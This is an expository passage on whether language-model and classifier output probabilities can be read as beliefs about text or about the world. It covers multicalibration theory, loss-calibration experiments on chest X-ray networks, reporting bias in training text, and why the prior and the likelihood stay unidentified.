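The third premise may be stronger than necessary. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a network's probabilities can be trustworthy even if they are far from the true distribution, provided that the network's expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any network of the same size can achieve.

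The property they establish is multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups at once and not just overall. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$ and a prediction $f(x)$, it requires

$$\big|\,E\big[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\big]\,\big| \le \gamma$$

for every function $c$ in some collection of "auditors", which take values between −1 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits the gap between the group's average outcome and its average prediction. The limit on that gap is $\gamma$ divided by the group's share of the population. In the theorem, the auditors are all the functions that a network with $k$ nodes can compute, so the groups are those that a small network could pick out.

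To prove this, suppose the network's predictions are too low for some group that a small network can identify. Attaching the small network to the large one and using it to raise the predictions for that group would lower the squared loss by more than $\gamma^2$, while adding about $k$ nodes. If the extra nodes barely change the lowest achievable loss, a network of the original size could also have done noticeably better, so the original network wasn't near the minimum for its size.

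The argument fails only at sizes where $k$ more nodes would reduce the lowest achievable loss by more than a threshold $\alpha$. Squared loss lies between 0 and 1, so there can't be many such drops. Błasiok and colleagues show that at all but $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes, every network within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss is multicalibrated with tolerance $\gamma=\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. With $k=100$, $\alpha=0.0001$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the tolerance is 0.01 and there are at most 1,020,000 exceptional sizes, about one in a thousand of the sizes up to a billion nodes. Average predictions are then within 0.1 of the truth for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but for a group that makes up a hundredth, the bound is 1, which any prediction satisfies.

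The theorem extends to cross-entropy and other proper losses, and adding a small penalty on network size removes the exceptional sizes. But the theorem requires a rich family of networks. Logistic regression can only apply a fixed S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, so its lowest-loss predictor need not even be calibrated overall.

Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns what networks can represent. They don't show that the usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, finds a network near the minimum loss for its size, or how much data that would take. The result still helps the argument from the training loss, because it is more believable that a trained network is near the best for its size than that it is near the truth. But the conclusion is also weaker, since a multicalibrated network can miss any distinction too subtle for the small auditors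 and can be badly wrong about rare groups.

### Testing outputs against the loss

If the training loss describes a network's outputs, changing the loss should change the outputs predictably. Caplin and colleagues tested this with CheXNeXt, a network that detects lung disease in chest X-rays. They trained it to detect only pneumonia, using cross-entropy with a weight of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 on the positive cases. About 1.3% of the 112,120 X-rays in the data set were labeled as pneumonia.

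The test was loss-calibration. Collect all the images that received a score $a$, and let $P(a,y)$ be the share of the data that has score $a$ and label $y$. The scores are loss-calibrated if, for every score $a$ that occurs and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_y P(a,y)\,L(a,y) \le \sum_y P(a,y)\,L(a',y)$$

Suppose a model trained with the 0.99 weighting gives 1,000 images a score of 0.5. If ten of them show pneumonia, 0.5 is the best single score for the group, and loss-calibration holds. If twenty do, changing all 1,000 scores to 0.67 would lower the loss, so loss-calibration fails. Under plain log loss, loss-calibration is the same as ordinary calibration.

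Caplin and colleagues averaged the scores over many training runs, sorted them into ten bins, and compared each bin's average score with its pneumonia rate. For every weight, the points lay close to the curve that loss-calibration predicts. The weighted networks overstated the risk of pneumonia by about the amount that would minimize their weighted losses. In their earlier paper, they also reversed the weighting formula, and the corrected scores matched the pneumonia rates.

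This is good evidence that the loss governed how these networks' outputs reflected what they had learned. But each run stopped early, and averaging over runs is known to reduce overconfidence on its own. Caplin and colleagues cite work in which single image classifiers of the same general type were overconfident, larger ones more so, although many of the most accurate later models were well calibrated. The result therefore supports the premise for a carefully regularised average of networks, but a single network may be less well calibrated.

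Like ordinary calibration, loss-calibration doesn't measure how much a network has learned. Under the 0.99 weighting, a classifier that gave every X-ray a score of 0.56 would be loss-calibrated, because 0.56 is the best single score when 1.3% of the images are positive.

The test also does not show how a network computes its scores. Caplin and colleagues prove that scores are loss-calibrated exactly when they could have come from an agent that starts with the correct prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and then minimises its expected loss. They stress that this is an "as if" model, so the network need not contain a posterior that it converts into a score.

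### When the loss changes what a network learns

The same experiment also tested whether training picks the best solution available to the network. If it does, networks trained with a given loss should do at least as well on that loss as networks trained with another. Caplin and colleagues corrected for differences in reporting to isolate differences in what the networks had learned. On the loss with a weight of 0.99, networks trained with that weight scored 0.01370, while those trained with a weight of 0.7 had a slightly lower loss of 0.01365. The gap is tiny, but networks trained with lower weights did better on every loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that training picks the best available solution (p = 0.001).

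The results were consistent with a looser model, in which some ways of learning carry a hidden penalty. Under this model, whatever the penalties are, swapping networks between two losses can't lower the total loss. Moving the 0.7 networks to the 0.99 loss lowers the total by 0.00005, but moving the 0.99 networks to the 0.7 loss raises it by 0.00012, so the full swap raises it by 0.00007. The support is modest, since the condition held in only 53% of the resampled data sets. The penalty is also inferred from the networks' behaviour, and it needn't correspond to computing time or anything else that developers pay for.

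Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found larger effects when the networks distinguished more than two classes. They imagined a hospital for which missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital could build this ratio into the training loss, or train with plain log loss and apply the ratio to the finished probabilities. They compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, with five training runs for each method. They scored both methods by the weighted loss, the same loss that weighted training is designed to minimise.

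| Class with extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after plain training, reweighted later | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

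Plain training had a better average score than weighted training in every comparison, using weighted training's own measure. In every comparison except infiltration, plain training's worst run beat weighted training's best. These figures use the best point in each run, chosen using the test images, which inflates the scores of both methods. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller. The hospital's measure of useful decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

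Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing a loss's reward for giving the right output, given what the network has learned, from its reward for learning more. Weighting gets the outputs right but can weaken the reward for learning. For example, two types of patient might be equally common, one with a 20% risk of pneumonia and the other with a 60% risk. Under plain log loss, a network that can't tell them apart should output 0.4 for everyone, and learning the difference lowers its expected loss by 0.086. Under the 99-to-1 weighting, the best outputs are all close to 1, at 0.985 for everyone before the network learns the difference and 0.961 and 0.993 afterwards. With the same total weight, learning the difference lowers the expected loss by only 0.0045, about a nineteenth as much.

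This explanation is less secure than the measurements. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the reward for learning when probabilities are extreme. In the example, it does so for distinctions between risks below 1%, and pneumonia was rare enough in their data that many X-rays probably fall in that range. They also consider a statistical explanation, that unweighted training makes more efficient use of the data. They object that unweighted training should then have done better even without later reweighting, and it didn't. But even an excellent probability estimate does badly on a weighted loss until someone applies the weights, so the statistical explanation remains open.

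Whichever explanation is right, the loss affected what the networks learned as well as how their outputs expressed it. In the coin example, changing Ben's penalties changes only his report, but changing a network's penalties can also change its posterior, as if Ben examined the coin less closely when he had less to gain from it. Reversing the weighting formula therefore recovers the probabilities that the weighted network learned, not the sharper ones that the same architecture would have learned under plain log loss.

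Knowing that the loss was plain log loss lets us interpret a base model's outputs, provided that they are calibrated. But log loss also helped determine which patterns in the text the model learned, so an observer can't separate out the loss to reveal a prior and a likelihood that existed independently of it. Neither X-ray study involved language models, although Shao and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models with a different strictly proper loss changed the text they generated. Two models trained on the same texts, one with log loss and the other with the Brier score, could both be calibrated and still give "heads" different probabilities after the same prompt, because they had learned to use different clues in it.

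## Are the predicted probabilities about text or about the world?

Suppose training has gone perfectly and the network's output equals $q$, the frequency of each next token in texts like those it learned from. A probability of 0.7 for "heads" is then a forecast about text. It is also the probability that the coin lands heads only if the writers described coin tosses in a particular way.

### Three tasks with three right answers

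Wagner and Abend separate three tasks with the same possible outputs, here "heads" and "tails". *Distribution estimation* means matching the source distribution, the one that generated the data. Pretraining is an example. *Target distribution estimation* means using those data to estimate another distribution, such as the probabilities of events. *Response prediction* means giving a single answer that scores as well as possible, for instance by being right most often.

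If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and people write about every head but only half of the tails, a hundred tosses produce about 70 passages with "heads" and 15 with "tails", so "heads" makes up 82% of the text. The right probability to output for "heads" is 0.82 for estimating the source distribution, 0.7 for estimating the distribution of events, and 1 for response prediction if the aim is to be right as often as possible. A network that output 0.7 would be right about the coin but would have a higher training loss than one that output 0.82.

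The text and event probabilities would be equal if every writer saw the result, always reported it truthfully, and used the same word for it. Wagner and Abend think training data rarely meet these conditions.

### What writers leave out

The gap between 0.7 and 0.82 is an example of *reporting bias*, people's tendency to mention some facts more readily than others. If $e$ is the probability of heads, and $r_H$ and $r_T$ are the shares of heads and tails that people write about, then

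$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{r_H}{r_T}$$

The odds of heads for this coin are 7 to 3, but people are twice as likely to report a head as a tail, so the odds in the text are 14 to 3. A fair coin would produce the same odds in the text if people were 14/3 times as likely to report a head as a tail. Even an unlimited number of passages would not, on their own, show which coin was tossed.

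People mostly leave out what a reader would assume anyway. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" appears 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitised books. If 95 bananas were yellow for every 5 that were green, writers would have to be about 82 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one.

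To measure the effect more widely, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. The books named a colour in about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. The colour the books named most often was the typical one for only 44% of the objects that have one. GPT-2, an early language model, chose the typical colour for 40% of these objects, and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words, for 43%, even though Paik and colleagues tried several prompts on both models and kept the best result for each object.

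Much larger models did better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models with prompts of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color". On the objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model was right 71% of the time, and 82% when the prompt began with five worked examples. The largest PaLM model was right 53% of the time without the examples and 81% with them. As the PaLM models grew, their answers also became more like the crowdworkers' judgements and slightly less like the colour counts in books.

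A better forecaster of text would produce these results, so they don't show that large models had stopped forecasting text and begun to describe the world. A writer who begins "It is known that most bananas have the color" will almost certainly continue with "yellow", even if that writer mentions a particular banana's colour only when it is green. RoBERTa ranked "green" first after a nearly identical prompt, which was a false statement about bananas and probably also a bad forecast of the text. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations along these lines: the large models may have memorised longer passages about typical colours, or they may have learned how "most" changes which colour follows. Nobody counted how such passages continue in the training data, so it is unconfirmed that the large models were forecasting text better.

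A well-chosen prompt can help only if people have written the fact down somewhere. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studies information that people almost always leave out of image captions. A caption for a picture of a cat and a dog seldom mentions which is on the left, how many animals there are, or that there are no parrots. The paper estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, describe a spatial relation visible in the image, and that 1.7% give a count. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time order, openly available models scored on average 54 points below people. Larger models and more data did not produce these skills by default.

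Some of the models that Kamath and colleagues tested learn by matching images to captions, not by predicting tokens, so their failures aren't direct evidence about log loss. But more data of the same kind can only bring a network closer to the distribution of captions, and captions rarely mention left and right. Giving the caption writers more demanding instructions did help, producing two to three times as many captions with counts and spatial relations for the same photographs. In terms of the formula, the instructions changed the reporting rates.

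### Several wordings for one event

Even unbiased writers can describe the same event in different words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they may mean the same thing. A model that splits its probability between them can rank a wrong answer above both. This complicates inferring event probabilities from a model's outputs, just as it complicated attributing beliefs in Keeling and Street's example of the director of *Fight Club*.

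Suppose a multiple-choice question has "whirlpool bath" as the correct answer and "puddle" as a wrong one. A model gives 0.20 to "whirlpool bath", 0.30 to "bath" and "bathtub" together, and 0.25 to "puddle". "Puddle" wins among the listed answers, although the model gives twice as much probability to wordings of the correct one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as

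$$\sum_{\ell}\big(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $\ell$ runs over the listed answers and $G_\ell$ contains every wording of answer $\ell$. In the example, the loss is at least 0.30.

The paper also shows when this can't affect the choice of answer. If the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, giving all of it to the runner-up would not change the winner. With 0.60 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.25 on "puddle", only 0.15 is left over and the gap is 0.35. "Whirlpool bath" therefore stays first, but its total probability could be anything from 0.60 to 0.75.

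### When the writers were making decisions

So far the writers have known the outcome and chosen whether and how to mention it. A writer who doesn't know the outcome may have to guess. A guess is a decision, so it depends on what the writer stands to lose by being wrong as well as on what the writer believes.

Wagner and Abend describe such text as a mixture over the rules that writers might be using:

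$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_f p(f \mid \text{prompt})\; p\big(f(b)=y\big)$$

Here $b$ is what the writer believes, $f$ is a rule for turning beliefs into words, and $p(f \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability that someone writing after this prompt is using that rule. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, different writers lead to very different outputs, even if every writer knows the coin's bias and the network has the lowest possible log loss in every case.

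| Who writes the next word | Best output for "heads" |
|---|---|
| Someone who saw the toss and always reports the result | 0.7 |
| Someone who saw the toss and reports every head but half of the tails | 0.82 |
| Someone who must guess and wants to be right as often as possible | 1 |
| Someone who must guess and loses four times as much by missing tails as by missing heads | 0 |
| 60% always report the result, 40% guess to be right as often as possible | 0.82 |

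In the fourth row, guessing "heads" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and guessing "tails" 0.7, so the writer always guesses "tails". The network then gives "heads" a probability of 0, although the writer knows the coin usually lands heads. An output of 0.82 could come from either a biased selection of reports or a mixture of reporters and guessers.

This limits what the argument from the training loss can establish. We know the loss that trained the network, and its output is still a prediction, but it may be predicting a person's decision. Ana and Ben had different beliefs and different losses, yet both wrote "bent". A network trained on their answers would give "bent" a probability of 1 whichever of them wrote it, so we couldn't tell from its output which of them thought the coin was probably fair. The ambiguity is now in the process that generated the data, because no training record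 lists the losses of the people who wrote the text.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a model with the exact distribution of text contains enough information to determine which sentences entail which others, provided that writers follow certain principles of cooperative communication. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes the assumed writers as preferring sentences that carry more information and avoiding ones that are long or complex. If one sentence already implies another, adding the second gives the reader nothing new, and this affects how often the two occur together. The proof depends on assuming these goals in advance, and the assumption is at best approximate because real writers also repeat themselves, flatter and mislead. Knowing which sentences entail which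 others also doesn't provide the probability that any of them is true.

Questions are especially likely to be followed by text whose writer has already settled on an answer. Wagner and Abend compare two prompts. One is the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", after which the probability of "are" should match how often writers use it there. The other quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow. If "are" is the most common continuation, the question should always be answered with "are", so its probability should be close to 1. Earlier researchers had assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities after both prompts, and they treated a difference as a fault. Similarly, a person's most probable date of birth may have a probability of only 0.3, but someone who has to name one date should always name that one. A model can therefore give an answer a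 high probability even when there is considerable doubt about whether it is right.

Wagner and Abend also treat the overconfidence that many researchers have measured as support for their account. This support is weak, because a network with poor information about the world could be overconfident too. Their prediction that the probability should be close to 1 also depends on how people answered such questions in the training text. As they note, people often add randomness to their guesses. If people in the text guessed "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30%, the best output would be a probability of 0.7 for "heads", even though guessing in those proportions is a poor strategy.

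Writers can also be wrong, so the share of people who give an answer can be much higher or much lower than the probability that the answer is right. Wagner and Abend cite a survey of American adults in which about 80% agreed that the Earth is round, 10% said that it is flat and 10% were unsure. A network that matched these answers would output that the Earth is flat in one reply out of ten. Now suppose many annotators label a photograph, each with an independent 70% chance of being correct, and 70% of them label it "cat". The photograph almost certainly shows a cat, but a classifier trained on the labels should give "cat" a probability of only 0.7.

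### Text written by other models

When the training text includes other models' output, the program that chose their tokens takes the place of the writer's loss. Suppose an older model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 and its developers publish its replies. A new network trained on those replies should output 0.7 if the developers sampled at temperature 1, 0.84 if they used temperature 0.5, and 1 if they used argmax decoding. Recovering the 0.7 requires knowing the decoding setting, and under argmax it can't be recovered even then. If the developers fine-tuned the older model, the reward they used also affects the new network's probabilities.

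Text written by language models can also leave out what people leave out. Kamath and colleagues examined the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model trained partly on captions written by a language model. They estimate that only 1.4% of the texts contain a usable negation and 0.6% a usable statement about time order. Both shares are small, though higher than in LAION.

### Can the event probability be recovered?

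The most direct way to handle competing wordings is to add up their probabilities, which requires a rule that assigns every possible reply to an event. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" are easy to combine, but Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" should go, and a long reply may describe several events at once. Even a perfect rule would solve only the wording problem. In the example where people write about only half of the tails, adding up every way of writing "heads" still gives 0.82.

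Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction, which compares each answer's probability after the question with its general probability in that kind of task. This removes the advantage of answers that are common regardless of the question. The resulting score can rank the listed answers, but it can't be read directly as the probability of an event.

Wagner and Abend prefer to ask the model to state a probability in words or figures, which they call second-order prediction. A writer who has to name one side of the coin does best by hiding the uncertainty. Asking for the chance of heads removes this conflict between being accurate and reporting what one believes, because the best answer is then "70%". The question is also about the event itself, so it doesn't matter how many ways there are to describe heads.

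When a base model states a probability in words, it is predicting text. After "The probability of heads is", it gives a distribution over the numbers that writers would put next. If 60% of them would write "70%" and the rest would write "50%", the best output is 0.6 for the first number and 0.4 for the second. A user who takes the most probable number gets 70%, and one who averages the numbers gets 62%. Some of the writers may be misinformed, and others may choose a number for its effect. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 30% might write "50%" because people complain more about storms they weren't warned about.

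Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated and that listing them is impractical for long outputs such as stories. They attribute these failures to the model's knowledge and reasoning, not to the objective, and expect further training to improve them. This defence works for a model that developers later reward for accurate probabilities, but not for one that is only pretrained, because the log loss in pretraining is lowest if the network reproduces the numbers that people write, including the wrong ones.

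The remaining proposal is to correct a model's verbal probabilities by measuring how they relate to known event probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who may need urgent care. Given one prompt, a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". When the same evidence is reworded, it assigns 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their probabilities add up to 0.60 each time. Dixon treats this total as a measurement rather than as the probability that the case is urgent, and the correction changes it to 0.51.

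The procedure begins with a fixed list of possible states and a decision about which phrases express each one. The researcher sets aside the probability of replies that fit none of them, rescales the rest to add up to one, and compares the result with a *reference posterior*, the correct probabilities of the states given the evidence, in a set of cases where these are known. With two states, the relation that Dixon fits has the form

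$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + d$$

where $p$ is the rescaled verbal probability, $\pi$ is the reference probability, and $\beta$ and $d$ are constants estimated from the cases. The researcher then inverts the relation to correct the model's outputs in new cases.

Some of the distortions described above have this form. Reporting heads twice as readily as tails gives $\beta=1$ and $d=\log 2$, and training on text that another model sampled at temperature 0.5 gives $\beta=2$ and $d=0$. The method can correct both even if nobody knows what caused them. It can't recover the probabilities when writers always guess the likelier side, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time then produces the same text as one that lands heads 90% of the time. Dixon's general condition is that whenever two reference posteriors differ, the resulting verbal probabilities must differ by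 at least a fixed proportion $c$ of that difference, with differences and errors measured in log odds. If the measurement error is at most $\delta$, the error after correction is at most $2\delta/c$, so the bound becomes useless as $c$ approaches zero.

Dixon tested the method on two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, using 520 artificial cases with three possible states and exactly known posteriors. He fitted the correction on 240 cases and kept 100 for the final test. There, the corrected probabilities were fairly close to the true ones, with an average Jensen–Shannon error (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of about 0.04 for each model. The correction raised the correlation between the spread of the models' probabilities and the real uncertainty of the cases from −0.001 to 0.74. In a separate test on 200 financial summaries, the phrase probabilities led to the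 right label 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the probabilities the models stated when asked.

In the artificial cases, the models could reply only with one of three codes, so these tests didn't cover grouping competing wordings. Both models had also been fine-tuned, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a base model. Above all, the method needs cases in which somebody already knows the right probabilities. Those cases, not the training loss, justify reading the corrected output as an event probability, and the procedure would be the same if nobody knew the loss.

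The correction may also hold only for the kind of prompt the researcher used to fit it. When Dixon paraphrased the prompts, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% of trials for one model and 100% for the other. When he moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, without changing any information, the figures fell to 71% and 81%.

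## Why do the prior and the likelihood stay unidentified once the loss is known?

Suppose developers trained a network with plain log loss, its outputs match the true frequencies, and we read those outputs as forecasts of its data. The training record then gives us the loss, one of the three unknowns.

Knowing the loss doesn't supply the prior or the likelihood, and many pairs of the two lead to the same output, as with Ana's 2/3 for the bent coin. How much stays unidentified depends on what the network predicts. An image classifier assigns probabilities only to labels, while a language model also assigns a probability to the text that serves as evidence.

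### Classifiers and the frequency of inputs

Imagine a medical test with two results, x = 1 and x = 0, and a classifier that outputs the probability of a condition A. Its output is 0.9 when x = 1 and 0.3 when x = 0. If $m$ is the share of patients with x = 1, the prior of A and the likelihood of x = 1 are

$$P(A) = 0.9\,m + 0.3\,(1-m), \qquad P(x{=}1 \mid A) = \frac{0.9\,m}{P(A)}$$

Both depend on $m$, which the classifier doesn't output.

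| | x = 1 in half of patients | x = 1 in a fifth of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Output when x = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output when x = 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prior of A | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probability of x = 1 in patients with A | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Probability of x = 1 in patients without A | 0.125 | 0.034 |

Someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell whether the test detects three quarters of the patients with A or fewer than half of them. Every value of $m$ fits the outputs, so the prior could be anything between 0.3 and 0.9.

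The outputs do fix the strength of the evidence from x = 1 relative to x = 0. The odds of A are 9 to 1 when x = 1 and 3 to 7 when x = 0. Each is the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, so dividing the first by the second cancels the prior odds and gives 21 in both columns. The two likelihood ratios are 6 and 0.29 in the left column, and 12.4 and 0.59 in the right column.

More training under log loss wouldn't narrow this down. The log loss on a complete record of input and label would split into two parts:

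$$-\log P(x, A) = -\log P(A \mid x) - \log P(x)$$

In classifier training, the frequency of an input affects how much that input counts in the average loss, but not which output is best for it.

When the hypothesis is an observable label, anyone with the training data can find the prior and the likelihood in that data by counting how often x = 1 occurs, or by counting the labels themselves, as with the X-rays, about 1.3% of which showed pneumonia. These counts don't show that the network stores either the prior or the likelihood. Counting also fails if nobody observes the hypothesis, for instance if nobody checks which coin came out of the box.

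### Sequences and latent variables

With a language model, we don't need to count inputs. If the test result and the diagnosis are both written as text, the model assigns a probability to each of the four combinations, and we can calculate $m$, the prior, and the likelihood from these. This fully determines the prior and the likelihood, though they describe what texts contain, which can differ from actual events.

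What the model doesn't give is a probability for anything that no text spells out. Statisticians represent such a hypothesis by a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model posits to explain observations. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, write the predictive distribution as an integral over a latent variable θ:

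$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}, \theta)\; \pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, d\theta$$

The sequence so far is $x_{1:n}$, and the posterior $\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n})$ is proportional to the prior $\pi(\theta)$ times the likelihood $p(x_{1:n} \mid \theta)$. Introductory treatments such as *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) usually condition the next observation on $\theta$ alone, leaving out $x_{1:n}$. They assume that past and future observations are independent given $\theta$, which suits coin tosses but not sentences.

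An ideal language model determines the left-hand side for every sequence. On the right-hand side, we can choose what θ is, its prior and its likelihood, as long as the integral comes out the same.

Two extreme choices of θ show how much freedom this is, since both reproduce every prediction exactly even though neither explains anything. We could let θ have only one possible value and put the whole predictive distribution into the likelihood. The prior is then 1, and no evidence can change it. Or we could let θ be the complete sequence, including future tokens. The likelihood is then 1 if that sequence starts with the observed tokens and 0 if it doesn't, so all the probabilities are in the prior, and learning consists of eliminating sequences.

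The prior and the likelihood stay unidentified even if we insist on a more natural latent variable. In the earlier box, 80% of the coins are bent and land heads 75% of the time, and 20% are fair. If we draw a fresh coin before every toss and put it back afterward, each toss lands heads with probability 0.7. A box with 40% double-headed coins and 60% fair ones gives the same probability, so no number of tosses could distinguish the two boxes.

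Allahverdyan (2020), in *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy*, studies this kind of case, in which the hidden and observed variables together would identify a model's parameters but the observed variable alone doesn't. He argues that such cases are not rare, because almost any model becomes nonidentifiable once it has enough unknown parameters. He alters the likelihood so that it has a single maximum, which in effect favors the candidate parameter values that leave the most uncertainty about the hidden variable. In his simulations, this did better than picking one of the equally good candidates at random. But the choice depends on the added preference, and someone with a different preference would choose differently from the same data.

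Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, define two parameter values as observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible observation. Equivalent boxes all share the 0.7, so it is identified, but they differ in their share of fair coins, so that share is not. A Bayesian can still assign probabilities to what is in the box, but the tosses won't change the relative probabilities of equivalent boxes. Someone who began by thinking the first box three times as probable as the second should still think so after a million tosses.

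### Relabelling the bias, and an urn without one

Tossing the same coin repeatedly is more informative, because each result then bears on the next. Suppose an observer's prior for the coin's bias θ is uniform, so that every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\theta} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

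We can instead describe the coin by φ = θ². The prior density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{\varphi})$, which is far from uniform, with half its weight below 0.25. The probability of heads given φ is $\sqrt{\varphi}$, and every integral comes out as before, so the observer's beliefs about the coin don't change. But calling a network's prior "flat" or "peaked" has no meaning until we say on what scale.

The same predictions can also come from a process with no unknown bias. In Pólya's urn scheme, an urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. After $n$ draws, $k$ of them white, the urn holds $k+1$ white balls out of $n+2$, so the next draw is white with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Anyone who has watched the draws knows exactly what is in the urn, so their only uncertainty about the next draw is which ball will be picked.

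A network that outputs $(k+1)/(n+2)$ might therefore be updating a uniform prior, or it might just count, add one and divide by $n+2$, and we can't tell which from its outputs for coin sequences.

### De Finetti's theorem

The urn and the uniform prior are more closely related than they look. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. Draws from the urn are exchangeable. For example, the sequence white, white, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, white, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

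The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence of heads and tails is exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution π over the bias such that, for every $n$ and every sequence with $k$ heads,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\pi(\theta)$$

The version in Fortini and Petrone adds that the share of heads converges to θ with probability one, and that the predictions converge to the same limit. So θ is the long-run share of heads, which an observer could measure given unlimited flips. This fixes the scale of θ and removes the freedom to relabel it. The theorem also applies to the urn. The share of white balls converges as the draws continue, and before the first draw the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This limit is a latent variable with a uniform prior, although the urn's rules don't include one.

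A prior can sometimes be recovered from the full set of its predictions. Fortini and Petrone cite Diaconis and Ylvisaker's result that if the predicted probability of heads is a linear function of the share of heads so far, for every number of tosses, the prior must belong to the Beta family. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the predicted probability of heads is then $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ determine the prior. The uniform prior is the case $a = b = 1$.

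However, the theorem guarantees a unique prior only among latent variables that make the tosses independent, with the same probability of heads each time. If we drop this requirement, the two extreme choices of θ reproduce the predictions just as well. So anyone who uses the theorem to identify a network's prior has already assumed what kind of latent variable the prior is over.

The prior describes the information behind the predictions, and it doesn't have to describe how the world came to be as it is. In an example from Fortini and Petrone, somebody draws balls from an urn with a fixed but unknown mixture of two colours. An observer who considers the order of the draws uninformative will predict as if the mixture had been picked at random from the prior π, although nobody picked it at random.

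A trained network may also fail to meet the theorem's condition, exchangeability. This condition requires each prediction to depend only on the counts of heads and tails so far, and heads-then-tails to be as probable as tails-then-heads after any history. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the first toss and 0.6 on the second, whatever the first result was. Then heads-then-tails has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and tails-then-heads has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. No distribution over biases can produce these probabilities, so this network has no prior in de Finetti's sense.

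Training can hardly avoid small errors of this kind. Fortini and Petrone explain that a weaker condition still yields a kind of prior. The condition is that the average of the possible next predictions always equals the current prediction. Predictions and frequencies then still converge to a common limit, and the distribution of this limit acts as a prior for the distant part of the sequence, which is approximately exchangeable. The example fails this condition too, because the prediction is certain to fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

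### What a limited number of tosses leaves open

De Finetti's theorem requires the probabilities of sequences of every length, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text. What can we learn from the probabilities of short sequences?

For $n$ tosses, the expression $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ contains no power of θ higher than $\theta^n$. The probabilities of all sequences of up to $n$ tosses therefore depend on the prior only through its first $n$ moments, which are the averages of θ, θ², ..., $\theta^n$. These moments are also probabilities of sequences, since the average of $\theta^n$ is the probability of $n$ heads in a row. The sequence probabilities therefore fix the first $n$ moments of the prior and nothing else about it.

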